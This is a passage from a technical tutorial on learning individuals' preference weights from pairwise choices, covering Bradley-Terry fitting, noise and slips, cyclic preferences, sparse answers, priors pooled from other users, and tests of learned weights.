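| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The large gap shrinks by 54% and the small one by 20%. No plan can now win more than 90% of the time, so the apparent gap can't exceed 2.20, no matter how strong the preference is.

This can distort the relative weights. Suppose a traveller choosing between two otherwise identical trips picks a direct trip over one with a change 99% of the time, and picks a window seat over another seat 60% of the time. A direct trip should then have about 11 times the weight of a window seat. A Bradley-Terry fit to many such answers with 10% slips would give it only 6.5 times the weight. If all the utility gaps in the queries are small, slips shrink them by nearly the same factor, so the ratios hardly change.

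Slips are more common in some settings than in others. In the second study of Boerstler and colleagues, people went against their usual answer on clear pairs at most 1% of the time, so slips can't have been much more frequent than that. But the researchers recruited people with good records on a survey platform and discarded sessions with failed attention checks. Even a slip rate of 1% would reduce the 4.60 in the table to 3.90.

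Ordinary surveys seem to be noisier. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* repeated eight prominent studies in which people compared profiles with several attributes, and found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random noise. People who see the same two profiles again moments later choose the same one only about 75% of the time. If independent slips were the only cause, that would imply a slip rate of about 15%, but near ties must account for some of the inconsistency.

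### Remedies and their costs

The simplest fix for a perceptron that never settles is to average the weights it held after each answer. Over the eleven passes that repeat, the structured perceptron's average is (0.68, 1.04), a ratio of 1.54, which makes B the best trip. The program needs only a running total, so averaging adds almost no computation. The total has to include the weights after every answer, because averaging only the weights from the end of each pass would favour the last answer in the list and make C the best trip. Averaging also makes the program slower to respond when the user really does change their mind.

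A Bradley-Terry or Bayesian learner can account for slips by replacing p, the predicted chance of an answer, with e + (1 − 2e)p in the likelihood, where e is the chance of a slip. This greatly reduces the influence of very surprising answers. An answer with a predicted chance of 1% normally pulls the weights with a strength of 0.99, but with e = 0.1 the strength is 0.07. For an answer with a predicted chance of 40%, the strength falls only from 0.60 to 0.46.

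The slip term matters most when the assumed reliability is high. In the example with four possible speed weights and a reliability of 100, the five answers leave a 56% probability for a weight of 0.6, which makes B best, and 44% for 0.4, which makes A best. One unexpected answer has almost overturned the choice of B. A slip rate of 10% changes these probabilities to 79% and 2%, with most of the remainder on 0.8.

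Modeling slips has two disadvantages. The log-likelihood is no longer concave, so a fitting algorithm can stop at a local peak, and a few answers aren't enough to estimate the slip rate. If the assumed rate is too high, the program will treat correct answers as slips when they differ from its predictions.

A program can estimate the error rate by repeating questions. If each answer flips independently with probability e, two answers to the same clear question agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 82% for e = 0.1. projoint, a tool for survey experiments, uses one repeated task to estimate reliability and corrects its estimates for the error. A single repetition gives very little information about one person, so this approach works best when a program can pool answers from many users.

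Repeating a question can also correct individual answers. If a person slips on 10% of answers to a clear question, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition helps much less with close pairs. If the person picks one plan 60% of the time, the majority of three picks it 65% of the time. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but a person who remembers the first answer may just repeat it. Both kidney studies shuffled the presentation for this reason. Each repetition uses up a question that could have compared two new plans.

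If the person's priorities are changing, the program can give old answers less weight. Suppose the latest answer counts fully and each earlier one counts half as much as the answer after it. With a reliability of 10 and no slip term, the probability that A is the best trip is then 78%, compared with 27% when all five answers count equally. The higher probability is appropriate if the traveller has started to care more about money, but misleading if the last answer was a slip. The discount also loses evidence, since all the answers together count for less than two full ones, however many the person gives. Reducing the weight by 10% per answer instead of 50% would raise that limit to ten.

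Keswani and colleagues point out that the suitable method depends on why the answers conflict. Giving more weight to recent answers makes sense when people have legitimately changed their minds, and a method that tolerates errors is better when the variation is random. It is often unclear from the choices alone which explanation applies. For example, someone who relies on fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what matters to them or may just be tired.

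The program can show the person the conflict and ask about it: "Last week you preferred C to A, and today you preferred A to C. Which is right, or do you like them equally?" The answer may reveal a slip, a tie or a new priority, and a free-text reason may reveal a feature missing from the model. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people their inconsistencies, but they didn't test whether this improves the learned weights. People may also pick an answer just to appear consistent.

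Asking people to confirm every choice immediately is less promising. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a confirmation message followed each answer, and people changed their answer in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated pair. Yet 12 to 14% of answers on the contested pairs went against the person's usual choice, so people evidently meant most of these answers when they gave them.

Conflicts over near ties are usually not worth resolving, but Boerstler and colleagues add an important exception. When someone chooses between two patients, the result matters to the patients even if the person choosing is indifferent.

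### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

Cycles, slips and unsuitable features all break the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, but the fitting algorithm will still return weights. With many answers, these weights approach the ones that minimise

average of [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

where q is the person's real chance of choosing a plan and p is the model's. The expression in brackets is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. This is the sense in which the fit approaches the closest Bradley-Terry model, the result of Pukdee and colleagues mentioned earlier. Pairs that come up more often in the queries have more influence on the average.

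For example, the wedding guest prefers the second of three trains to both the first and the third. With only price and arrival time as features, the fitted utility changes by the same amount from the first train to the second as from the second to the third. If eight queries compare the first two trains and two compare the last two, the guest chooses the later, cheaper train in eight cases out of ten. The fitted model then predicts an 80% preference for going later and cheaper, and the planner picks the third train, which misses the wedding. If we reverse the numbers of queries, it picks the earliest and most expensive train. No mixture of these queries ranks the guest's favourite alone at the top, even though the guest's answers are all consistent.

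More data doesn't correct this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues created choice probabilities that no Bradley-Terry model can match, then trained a model on 128 to 131,072 comparisons. As the number of comparisons grew, the learned scores approached their theoretical target, and their error fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the choices did fit a Bradley-Terry model, that average error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

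The fitted model can also get the direction of a preference wrong. Suppose the traveller chooses A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% of the time, and C over A 62% of the time. If each trip has its own score and the program asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted model predicts that the traveller will choose A over C 67% of the time, when the actual rate is 38%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a related case with groups of chatbot responses.

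In the example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, one group has the advantage in direct comparisons but the lower average fitted score.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) splits the log-odds for every pair into a part that follows a ranking and a part that accounts for cycles. In the traveller's case, the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A. The cyclic part is their average, 1.5, which leaves 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for the ranking. The ranking therefore puts A ahead of B by 0.5 and ahead of C by 1. Adding the cyclic part back to the −1 gives 0.5, the original preference for C over A.

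The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead of C by only 0.71, so it doesn't recover the ranking part cleanly even when every pair appears equally often. The drawback of the richer model is its size. It uses three numbers to describe the possible cycles among four plans, but 171 for 20 plans. Okahara and colleagues use a prior that keeps most of these numbers close to zero, and they applied the model to dominance contests between animals, not to people's preferences. A planner also needs a rule for choosing when no plan beats all the others.

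If the shape of the response curve is the only thing wrong, a program can learn the curve from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does this for sports results and ranks competitors better than the standard model in most cases. But it is probably better to check the features first. In a simulation in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026), leaving a non-linear term out of the utility hurt predictions much more than assuming the wrong kind of noise. With the term missing, the error in the predicted probabilities was 0.00613, and getting the noise wrong as well raised it only to 0.00617.

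### Cognitive models of choice

Another approach is to model how people reach a decision. In a *drift-diffusion model*, evidence for the two options builds up with random variation until it reaches a threshold. Close pairs take longer and produce more errors, which matches the slow, unstable answers in the kidney studies. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) compared models of individual people on two sets of kidney decisions. The drift-diffusion model predicted 89% of answers in the first set and 88% in the second, while Bradley-Terry predicted 90% and 78%.

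De Peuter and colleagues use a model in which people have a fixed utility but perceive it imperfectly. A person gets a noisy impression of each option's total utility and compares the options on each feature, occasionally making mistakes. The person combines this evidence and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Adding a dominated option changes the evidence, so the model can explain the London example without assuming that anyone's preferences have changed.

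The researchers tested their model on people's judgments of which of two voting districts was more compact. It predicted new answers only slightly better than Bradley-Terry, reducing the total prediction error by about 2%. The two models' learned utilities differed much more. When the researchers used these utilities to rank districts that other participants had ranked separately, their model's order matched the participants' for about 81% of pairs, compared with 58% for Bradley-Terry. Two models can therefore predict answers almost equally well and still lead a planner to different choices.

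The ranking test covered only six sets of districts, and the cognitive model needed a carefully chosen prior to do well. On a dataset of choices between cars, a simpler extension of Bradley-Terry predicted better. The cognitive model is also too slow to compute directly, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. Training requires many example options, and the networks work only for a fixed number of options per query.

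## When there are too few informative answers

A program can tell that something is wrong when answers conflict, but usually not when they contain too little information, because some weight vector will fit the few answers there are. Papers use the word *sparsity* for three different things. First, people may give few answers. In the heart study of Zilberstein and colleagues, 26 people finished after 39.8 queries on average, but another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3. Second, people may give plenty of answers that reveal little, for instance because the plans in each pair never differ in an important feature. Third, people may care about only a few of the features, so that most of their true weights are zero, which makes learning easier only if the program assumes it.

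### A weight that no answer reveals

Suppose the traveller also cares about changing trains. We add a third feature, directness, which is 1 for a direct trip, 0.5 for one change and 0 for two. Trips A, B, C and D all have one change, so the third entry of every feature difference is 0. For B over A, Δ is now (−0.5, 0.6, 0). Changing the weight on directness from 0 to 1,000 would change neither the utility gap nor the probability of the traveller's answer.

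Learners return a number for this weight anyway. A Bradley-Terry fit with a quadratic penalty centred on zero returns 0, and a perceptron returns whatever weight it started with. Suppose a new trip, F, has features (0.3, 0.7, 1). F is slightly more expensive and slower than B, but it is direct. It beats B if the weight on directness is more than a fifth of the sum of the other two weights. The earlier Bradley-Terry fit with λ = 0.01 becomes (3.04, 7.70, 0) and picks B. The preference perceptron with starting weights of 1 and a step size of 0.1 ends at (0.93, 1.11, 1) and picks F. Each choice depends on a directness weight that the traveller's answers did not affect.

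A program can detect this before it asks a single question, because the problem lies in the pairs. It computes the average of ΔΔᵀ over all n queries, known as the Gram matrix:

Σ = (1/n) × sum of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

The *rank* of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the feature differences vary. If the rank is below the number of features, some nonzero vector v satisfies v · Δ = 0 for every query, and adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves every utility gap unchanged. The three-feature trips have rank 2, and v is (0, 0, 1). Two features that always vary together by the same amount also lower the rank, and the entries of v for those features are (1, −1).

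A feature can also vary, but too little to be useful. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ measures this. It is the average squared change in the utility gaps when the weights move a distance of 1 in the direction that affects the gaps least. With only cheapness and speed, the trip queries have eigenvalues of 0.253 and 0.0069. The smaller one corresponds to the direction (0.74, 0.67), in which both weights increase together. All four queries were trade-offs between cheapness and speed, so we can learn a lot from them about the balance between the two weights but little about their overall size. Adding directness gives a third eigenvalue of exactly zero.

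Zhu and colleagues bound the error in utility gaps. Ge and colleagues extend this bound to the weights themselves by dividing it by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue. For the two-feature trips, this makes the bound 12 times larger, and if the eigenvalue is zero, there is no bound. Eigenvalues depend on units, so comparing them only makes sense after scaling the features.

### Learning from pairs someone else picked

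If people answer without error, even feature differences with full rank don't guarantee that the weights can be learned. In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, every pair contains a dominated plan. The feature differences could include (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1), which have full rank, but travellers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still give the same answer to every comparison. These weight vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 (about 0.71) away from one of them.

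The same pairs do reveal the weights if people make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A traveller with weights (4, 6) would choose a trip that is 0.1 cheaper and otherwise identical 60% of the time, and one that is 0.1 faster 65% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are 0.4 and 0.6, and their ratio of 1.5 matches the ratio of the weights. Ge and colleagues point out that noise with a known structure adds information to each answer, although people usually expect noise to make learning harder.

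It would be unwise to rely on this. After 100 answers to each of those two questions, the standard error of each log-odds is still about 0.2, so we couldn't tell with any confidence which weight is larger. The assumption is also implausible here, because hardly anyone picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical trips 40% of the time. If the traveller notices that one trip is dominated and always rejects it, the answers no longer determine the ratio, and the program's estimate of it depends on the penalty.

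Noise can hinder even the easier task of predicting which plan a person truly prefers. If the pairs are all close to ties, the answers are close to coin flips. Someone who picks the better plan 51% of the time would have to answer the same question about 6,800 times before the majority was right with 95% probability. Ge and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no learner can predict preferences efficiently for every possible source of pairs under Bradley-Terry or Thurstone noise. Efficient learning is possible if the pairs are spread widely enough that near ties are rare.

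### How far chosen pairs can go

A program that constructs its own pairs can halve the range of possible weights with each correct answer, as happened when the traveller preferred B to C and B to D.

The algorithm of Ge and colleagues repeats this binary search in one direction after another. With m features and weights that sum to one, there are m − 1 directions.

1. Pick a direction in the space of weights and find how far the possible weights extend along it.
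2. Construct two plans that tie for weights halfway along.
3. Ask the question and keep the half that agrees with the answer.
4. Repeat until the width is at most 2ε/√(m − 1), then turn to a new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
5. Return the centre of the box that remains.

Half the diagonal of this box is ε, so the centre is within ε of the true weights. Each direction takes roughly log(√m/ε) questions, so the total is on the order of m log(√m/ε). For ε = 0.05, the traveller with two features needs four questions. With six features, there are five directions with five questions each, or 25 in total. Halving ε adds only one question per direction. But the program has to find plans with exactly the right feature differences, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge can be hard.

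No method can do much better. Zilberstein and colleagues prove, by counting the possible sequences of answers, that any algorithm needs on the order of m log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. For the traveller, we can place 15 weight vectors along the range of possible weights so that neighbours are slightly more than 0.1 apart. Three questions with two possible answers each produce only eight sequences, so at least two of the 15 vectors lead to the same sequence and the same estimate, which can't be within 0.05 of both. At least four questions are therefore needed, and binary search needs only four. With more features, the number of such vectors grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(m−1), and its logarithm gives the bound. Allowing people to answer "no preference" changes only the constant factor in the bound.

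With six features, the weights can vary in five directions. If a person quits after eight answers, the program can halve the range of possible weights fewer than two times per direction on average, so the weights remain very uncertain however well it chooses its questions.

When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues ask each question many times and follow the majority. If the votes are nearly even, the true weights probably lie close to the cut, and the program stops searching in that direction. Their proof requires about

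4 log(1/r) / (p₀ − ½)²

repetitions, where r is the error rate allowed per question and p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the true weights are ε/√(m − 1) from the cut. For six features, an ε of 0.05, a reliability of 10 and 95% confidence in the whole search, that comes to about 8,000 repetitions of each question, or 200,000 answers. Halving ε now roughly quadruples the repetitions. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it also assumes that someone answering the same question for the thousandth time makes fresh, independent errors. For real people it mainly shows that repetition is a poor way to buy precision. The 26 people in the heart study needed between 17 and 74 queries for six features, with an algorithm that tolerates small mistakes instead of repeating questions.

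### Centres and signs

If the answers don't determine the weights, the program's assumptions do, and the centre of the prior has the most influence. With a prior centred on zero, the program treats an untested feature as irrelevant, so it picks B over the direct trip F. With a prior centred on equal weights, it gives directness as much weight as speed and low cost, so it picks F before any answers. Neither prior is neutral, and the meaning of "equal" weights also depends on how the features are scaled.

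Requiring non-negative weights is usually safer. It assumes the answer to one dominated query per feature, such as whether a cheaper trip is better if all else is equal. With six features, this excludes 63 of the 64 combinations of signs without asking the person anything. The assumption is wrong for a traveller who enjoys long train journeys.

Some programs also make the weights sum to one. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) does this when fitting a Bradley-Terry model to people's comparisons of robot movements. This fixes the overall size of the weights, so the scale of the features determines how reliable people's answers are under the model. The trips' features range from 0 to 1, so the utilities of two trips can differ by at most 1, and no preference can have a probability above 73%. The best fit to the traveller's four answers then puts all the weight on speed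 and ranks D first, even though the traveller preferred B to D. With a separate reliability multiplier of 100, the speed weight becomes 0.63 and B ranks first.

### People who care about only a few features

An *L1 penalty* subtracts a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights from the log-likelihood. Like the penalty in the max-margin program of Teso and colleagues, it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, work out how much it can save. With d features, of which only k matter, the best achievable squared error in the utility gaps falls from the order of d/n to

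k log(d/k) / n

where n is the number of answers. If 5 features out of 100 matter, k log(d/k) is 15 instead of 100, so a learner might need around a seventh as many answers. With two out of six, it is 2.2 instead of 6, and the saving is much smaller.

Trying every set of k features would reach this rate, but there are far too many sets to try. The L1 penalty comes close, even when k is unknown, if two conditions hold. The penalty's strength, relative to the average log-likelihood, should fall in proportion to 1/√n. The feature differences also have to satisfy a version of the eigenvalue test for weight vectors concentrated on a few features. Without the second condition, Yao and colleagues can prove only that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n. The trips fail this condition once we add directness, since no penalty can recover a weight that doesn't affect any answer. With the penalty, the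 estimated weight on directness would be zero, just as it would be for a traveller who had shown complete indifference to changes.

The constants in the theorem are large. If two of six features matter, the values Yao and colleagues give for the Bradley-Terry model make the bound uninformative at 95% confidence until a person has given roughly 14,000 answers. The experiments are more encouraging, though they also use many more answers than one user would give. With 100 simulated features, the L1 penalty beat plain maximum likelihood by the widest margin when answers were few and most weights were zero. On real comparisons of chatbot responses, Yao and colleagues trained only the 2,048-input last layer of a language model. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%, and with 800 comparisons it kept about 4.5% of the weights. Those comparisons came from many people, so the result doesn't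 show that individuals have sparse preferences.

With very few answers, the L1 penalty can drop a feature that matters. If we subtract 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, the fitted weights for the traveller's four answers are (0, 4.3). The zero implies that the traveller doesn't care about money, which contradicts the preference for B over D. The penalty has no effect if the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, because the sum of their absolute values is then always one.

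### Borrowing from other users

Suppose a program has the weights of 50 earlier travellers. One has a speed weight of 0.2, four have 0.4, 25 have 0.6 and 20 have 0.8. The program uses these shares as the prior for the next traveller, assumes a reliability of 10, and recommends whichever of the original four trips is best under the average weights. In every question, one trip scores 0.2 higher on cheapness and the other scores 0.2 higher on speed, as with C and B.

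The new traveller is unusual, with a speed weight of 0.2, so A is the best trip. The traveller picks the cheaper plan in each of the first three questions. The posterior probabilities are then 14% for a speed weight of 0.2, 27% for 0.4, 51% for 0.6 and 8% for 0.8. The average speed weight is 0.504, just high enough for the program to recommend B, which gives the traveller 0.28 less utility than A. Choosing the cheaper plan all three times is the strongest evidence of a low speed weight that these questions can provide, so no other answers would have led the program to recommend A.

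After thirty questions, a traveller like this will have picked the cheaper plan about 23 times. The posterior probability is then 62% for a weight of 0.2, 38% for 0.4, and less than 1% for the higher weights, and the program recommends A.

The table compares this prior with one that gives each of the four weights a probability of 25%. It shows expected regret, averaged over all the answers a person might give.

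| Traveller | Earlier users' prior, 3 answers | Equal prior, 3 answers | Earlier users' prior, 30 answers | Equal prior, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the population | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Speed weight 0.6 (half of people) | 0 | 0.057 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Speed weight 0.2 (2% of people) | 0.28 | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

After three answers, the prior based on earlier users cuts average regret by more than two thirds, but it makes the unusual traveller's regret seven times as large. Someone who saw only the average would recommend this prior.

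How fast a prior fades depends on how informative the answers are, as well as how many there are. Suppose the three questions had instead offered the same trade-off as A and D, which are much further apart. If the traveller picked the cheaper plan each time, the average speed weight would fall to 0.38, and the program would already recommend A. A program that relies on a strong prior should ask some early questions that could prove the prior wrong.

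In practice, nobody knows earlier users' weights exactly. A *hierarchical model* assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution together with each person's weights. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, the penalty on a new person's weights becomes

½ (w − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (w − μ)

When earlier users differ widely, S is large, the penalty is weak and the prior loses influence quickly. In the heart study, the amount of variation between participants depended on the feature. The average weight on miles travelled was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the average is a decent guess for a new participant. For patients who are biologically hard to match, the average weight was 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so it is a poor guide to any one person's weight.

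We can also use the covariance to guess a weight that the person's own answers give no information about. Suppose the weights on speed and directness both have a standard deviation of 2 among earlier travellers, with a correlation of 0.5. If the new traveller's speed weight is 4 above average, the model predicts a directness weight 2 above average. This guess is reasonable for most people in a hurry, but it is based on other travellers, and we can check it for this one only by asking a question that varies directness.

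### Fewer weights per person

Pooling can also reduce the number of weights to learn. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) models a chatbot user's preferences as a weighted sum of a few base scoring functions shared by all users. The method starts from a table of answers, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It factors this table into a few patterns and each user's weight on each pattern, then refines both by maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood. For a new user, it learns only one weight per base function, using logistic regression with a quadratic penalty. Each new question compares the two responses whose utility gap has the largest standard error.

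The base functions don't have a fixed meaning, because one can replace them with mixtures of each other and adjust the users' weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. People therefore can't read or correct these weights as they could a weight on cost.

Low-rank models also have a more serious drawback, which is that they can't learn a taste that the shared functions can't express, however many answers the person gives. In the hierarchical model, enough informative answers eventually outweigh the prior. If everyone in the training data who liked speed also disliked changing trains, a low-rank model may have a single function that combines the two tastes. It could then never represent a traveller who likes fast trains and doesn't mind changing. More data from other people doesn't always improve predictions either. The pooled language model predicted every group's kidney decisions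 less well than individual models did.

Pooling can also guide the choice of questions. *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling* (Boroomand and Wright, 2025) combines a similar factorisation with a rule that picks the pair expected to most improve the final film recommendation.

### How much a few answers help

Recent work on personalised reward models, which score text for an individual user, gives some idea of what the first few answers are worth. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracy on a personalised version of Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot responses, for models trained with different numbers of answers per user:

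| Answers per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

The third answer brought the largest gain and the fourth brought none. The uncertainty is about two percentage points either way, so the exact shape of the curve isn't reliable, and four answers are too few to show that accuracy has levelled off. Adding 50 user prototypes, which let the model use information from similar people, raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3% on this data and from 65.3% to 67.5% on PRISM, another set of conversations with individual users' ratings. The gain on this data is within the margin of error.

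Shenfeld and colleagues found that five answers from a simulated new user were enough for their method to beat a standard reward model that treats everyone alike. The method needed 10 to 20 answers to determine a user's weights, and it matched the standard approach's performance with up to 30 times fewer answers. In a test with real people, participants preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

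Papers differ in how many answers they count as few. *LoRe* (2025), another low-rank method, trains its model on 45 examples from each earlier user, then gives it nine from each new one. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new people, allows 50 comparisons per new user on a set of Reddit summaries, which is more than most people in the heart study answered.

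Other information about a person can sometimes replace comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate texts using only a profile built from a user's past content. On three datasets, this method matched VPL, the strongest factorised reward model tested, even though VPL had learned from the same users' labelled preferences. GPO, another method that needs labels, scored slightly higher, by about 0.005 on a measure of word overlap.

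All these systems had large amounts of data from other users, and most started from a language model that already represents text in detail. A planner with six features and no earlier users has neither advantage. The results are also averages, so they don't show how well the systems work for people like the traveller with a speed weight of 0.2.

### Priors and features from language models

When there are no earlier users, a language model can provide a starting point. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to someone choosing news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Each feature's weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation that decreases steadily from the highest-ranked feature to the lowest.

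This prior assumes that opinions about science vary more than opinions about lower-ranked features, not that people like science. The program therefore asks about science earlier and adjusts that weight more readily. If a feature is ranked too low, a person who cares deeply about it has to give much more evidence, because cutting the standard deviation to a third makes the penalty nine times as strong.

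The program then picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, with two features on each side, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with example articles. Handa and colleagues tested this with about 40 people per condition. Each person answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real articles in 15 pairs. The Bayesian model predicted these choices better than a language model that saw the same questions and answers, and its questions worked better than pairwise questions the language model wrote on its own. So in this study the language model was more useful for proposing features and wording questions than for tracking a person's weights.

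A language model can also propose the weights themselves. Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT six examples from human experts, then asked it to turn instructions to a household robot into weights. For a robot searching a house at night without waking a child, suitable weights might be 0 for speed, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for safety. They also learned weights from demonstrations and from comparisons of the robot's movements. Of the three methods, comparisons worked best. Comparing groups of movements, where all the movements in a group were generated with the same weights, was 17.8% more effective than comparing single movements, because differences between groups are easier to see.

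The proposed weights could serve as the centre of a prior. The user's comparisons would then correct those weights if, for instance, the user was in a hurry.

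## Testing the weights before a planner uses them

A learner returns weights even when the person's answers were few or contradictory. Before a planner uses them, we need to know how well they predict the person's choices and whether the person likes the plans they lead to. Five tests help with this, and each misses some errors that the others can catch.

### Held-out comparisons

The simplest test is to fit the weights without some of the person's answers, then count how many of those answers the weights predict. The answers left out must not influence any other decision, such as the strength of the penalty. The learned weights should also predict more answers than equal weights on all features, which may do far better than the 50% expected from coin flips.

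A few held-out answers give only a rough estimate of how well the weights predict one person's answers. If the weights predict 80% of someone's answers in the long run, the score on ten questions has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so 60% and 100% are both plausible results.

The test should include close pairs between good plans as well as random pairs, because accuracy on random pairs alone can be misleading. Suppose the traveller's true speed weight is 0.6 and the learner estimates 0.8. If the feature differences in the test pairs point in every direction equally often, the estimate predicts 89% of the traveller's true preferences, yet the planner picks trip D when B is best. In half of these pairs, one plan dominates the other, so any positive weights predict the preference correctly. Accuracy on the other half is only 78%. The planner has to choose among the few best plans,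 where the comparisons are closer still.

It also helps to test the weights on the problem the planner will face. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much a language model improved after training with them. It found that accuracy on examples from the training set predicted this improvement much better than accuracy on a general benchmark, which correlated negatively with improvement.

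### Repeated answers as a yardstick

No weights can predict every answer of a person who answers the same question differently on different days. Repeating some of the test pairs shows how high a score could be. Suppose two answers to the same question agree 75% of the time. If the person is equally unsure about every pair, they make their usual choice 85% of the time, so a perfect model of their preferences would score 85%. If they are certain about half the pairs and choose at random on the rest, the best possible score is 75%. The best possible score therefore lies between 75% and 85%. Weights that score 74% are close to it, but the same score would be poor for the clear kidney cases described earlier, on which people almost never changed their answers.

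In *Clinical validation of a graphical method for radiation therapy plan quality assessment*, Ventura, Dias and colleagues (2020) tested how consistently three oncologists chose between radiotherapy plans. Each oncologist compared two plans for each of 20 patients, and saw four of the pairs a second time with the plans' positions swapped. They repeated their earlier choice in only 6 of 12 cases. The repeated pairs were among the most similar, so this result understates how consistent the oncologists were overall.

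The researchers also learned weights from the majority's choices. Depending on how they grouped the organs, these weights agreed with 44 or 46 of the 60 individual choices. Weights that one oncologist set by hand agreed with 45. When the researchers counted disagreements on nearly equal plans as agreements, agreement rose from 45 to 55. These results are weak evidence for the learned weights, because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same 20 pairs and chose the threshold for a near tie after seeing the results.

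Repeats can't reveal a mistake that someone makes both times, such as misreading a unit.

### Resampling the answers

A program can use the *bootstrap* to find out how much the weights depend on a few answers. It draws as many answers as the person gave, at random and with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others drop out. It then fits new weights to the drawn answers, records the best plan under those weights, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

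For the traveller's four original answers, we can calculate the result exactly. With a max-margin fit and non-negative weights that sum to one, B is the best trip in 68% of resamples, D in 32% and A in 0.4%. D comes first whenever a resample omits the preference for B over D, because no other answer sets an upper limit on the speed weight. The choice of B depends on that one answer, so the program should ask the traveller to compare B and D again.

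Stable weights can still be wrong. Resampling doesn't reveal a missing feature, since the feature is missing from every resample, and a strong prior keeps the weights stable even if the prior doesn't suit the person. Resampling can also make weights look too unstable when the program chose its own queries. If a resample leaves out an answer, the program can't ask another question about the same trade-off, as it might have done during the session.

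### Regret with simulated users

Calculating regret requires the person's true weights, which we know only for simulated users. The researcher draws true weights, generates answers from them, fits new weights to the answers and measures the regret of the planner's choice. A computer can repeat this thousands of times, which makes it easy to find the worst regret as well as the average.

Tests on simulated users are weak because those users usually obey the learner's own assumptions. They value exactly the features the learner sees, add them up linearly and make errors of the expected kind. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of error. They trained a neural network to infer three preferences about how a robot should set a table, using ten answers per simulated user. When the users made no errors,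 the network got all three preferences right 72% of the time. At a noise level the researchers call typical, this fell to 17%, a drop that a test with only error-free users would have missed. Training the network on equally noisy answers didn't help (13%), which suggests that ten such answers contain too little information.

A useful simulation therefore includes users who break the assumptions. Some could choose the worse plan by mistake even when the better one is obvious, have a hard deadline, or care about a feature the learner can't see. If regret stays low for these users, the method is more likely to work for real people, although the simulation covers only the problems its designer thought of.

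### Blind choices

The most direct test is to have the person choose between a plan made with the learned weights and one made with a sensible baseline, such as equal weights or the average weights of earlier users, without knowing which is which. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* describes one way to do this. The researchers gave the plans random labels and assigned them to oncologists who hadn't worked on those cases. When testing personal weights, the judge has to be the person whose weights were learned, so hiding the origin of each plan is even more important.

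*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of selecting queries. It asked 193 online workers about policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each worker answered one set of random queries and one set from a robust method, which looks for the policy with the highest worst-case utility. Half answered the random set first and half the robust set, and other questions in between helped them forget their earlier answers. Each worker then chose between the policies the two methods recommended. The robust method did 21% better, in line with earlier simulations.

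Both of those policies came from elicitation, so the test doesn't show whether either was better than a policy chosen without asking the person anything. In the puzzle study with 30 people, participants preferred an untrained baseline to both learners after ten queries.

Johnston and colleagues also describe an older study that came close to measuring regret with real people. Its 40 participants went through 100 apartments and listed their preferences, then compared the apartments they had rated highly with those the elicitation method favoured. This check works only when a person can review the whole catalogue.

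If people prefer the learned plan 60% of the time, a test needs about 190 blind choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. People may also choose differently when the result matters. In a trial of machine-made radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer, reported by the medical news site Hospital Healthcare, physicians chose these plans over human-made ones 83% of the time in a simulation but only 61% of the time when treating patients. These plans didn't come from pairwise comparisons, but weights learned from hypothetical choices could have the same problem.

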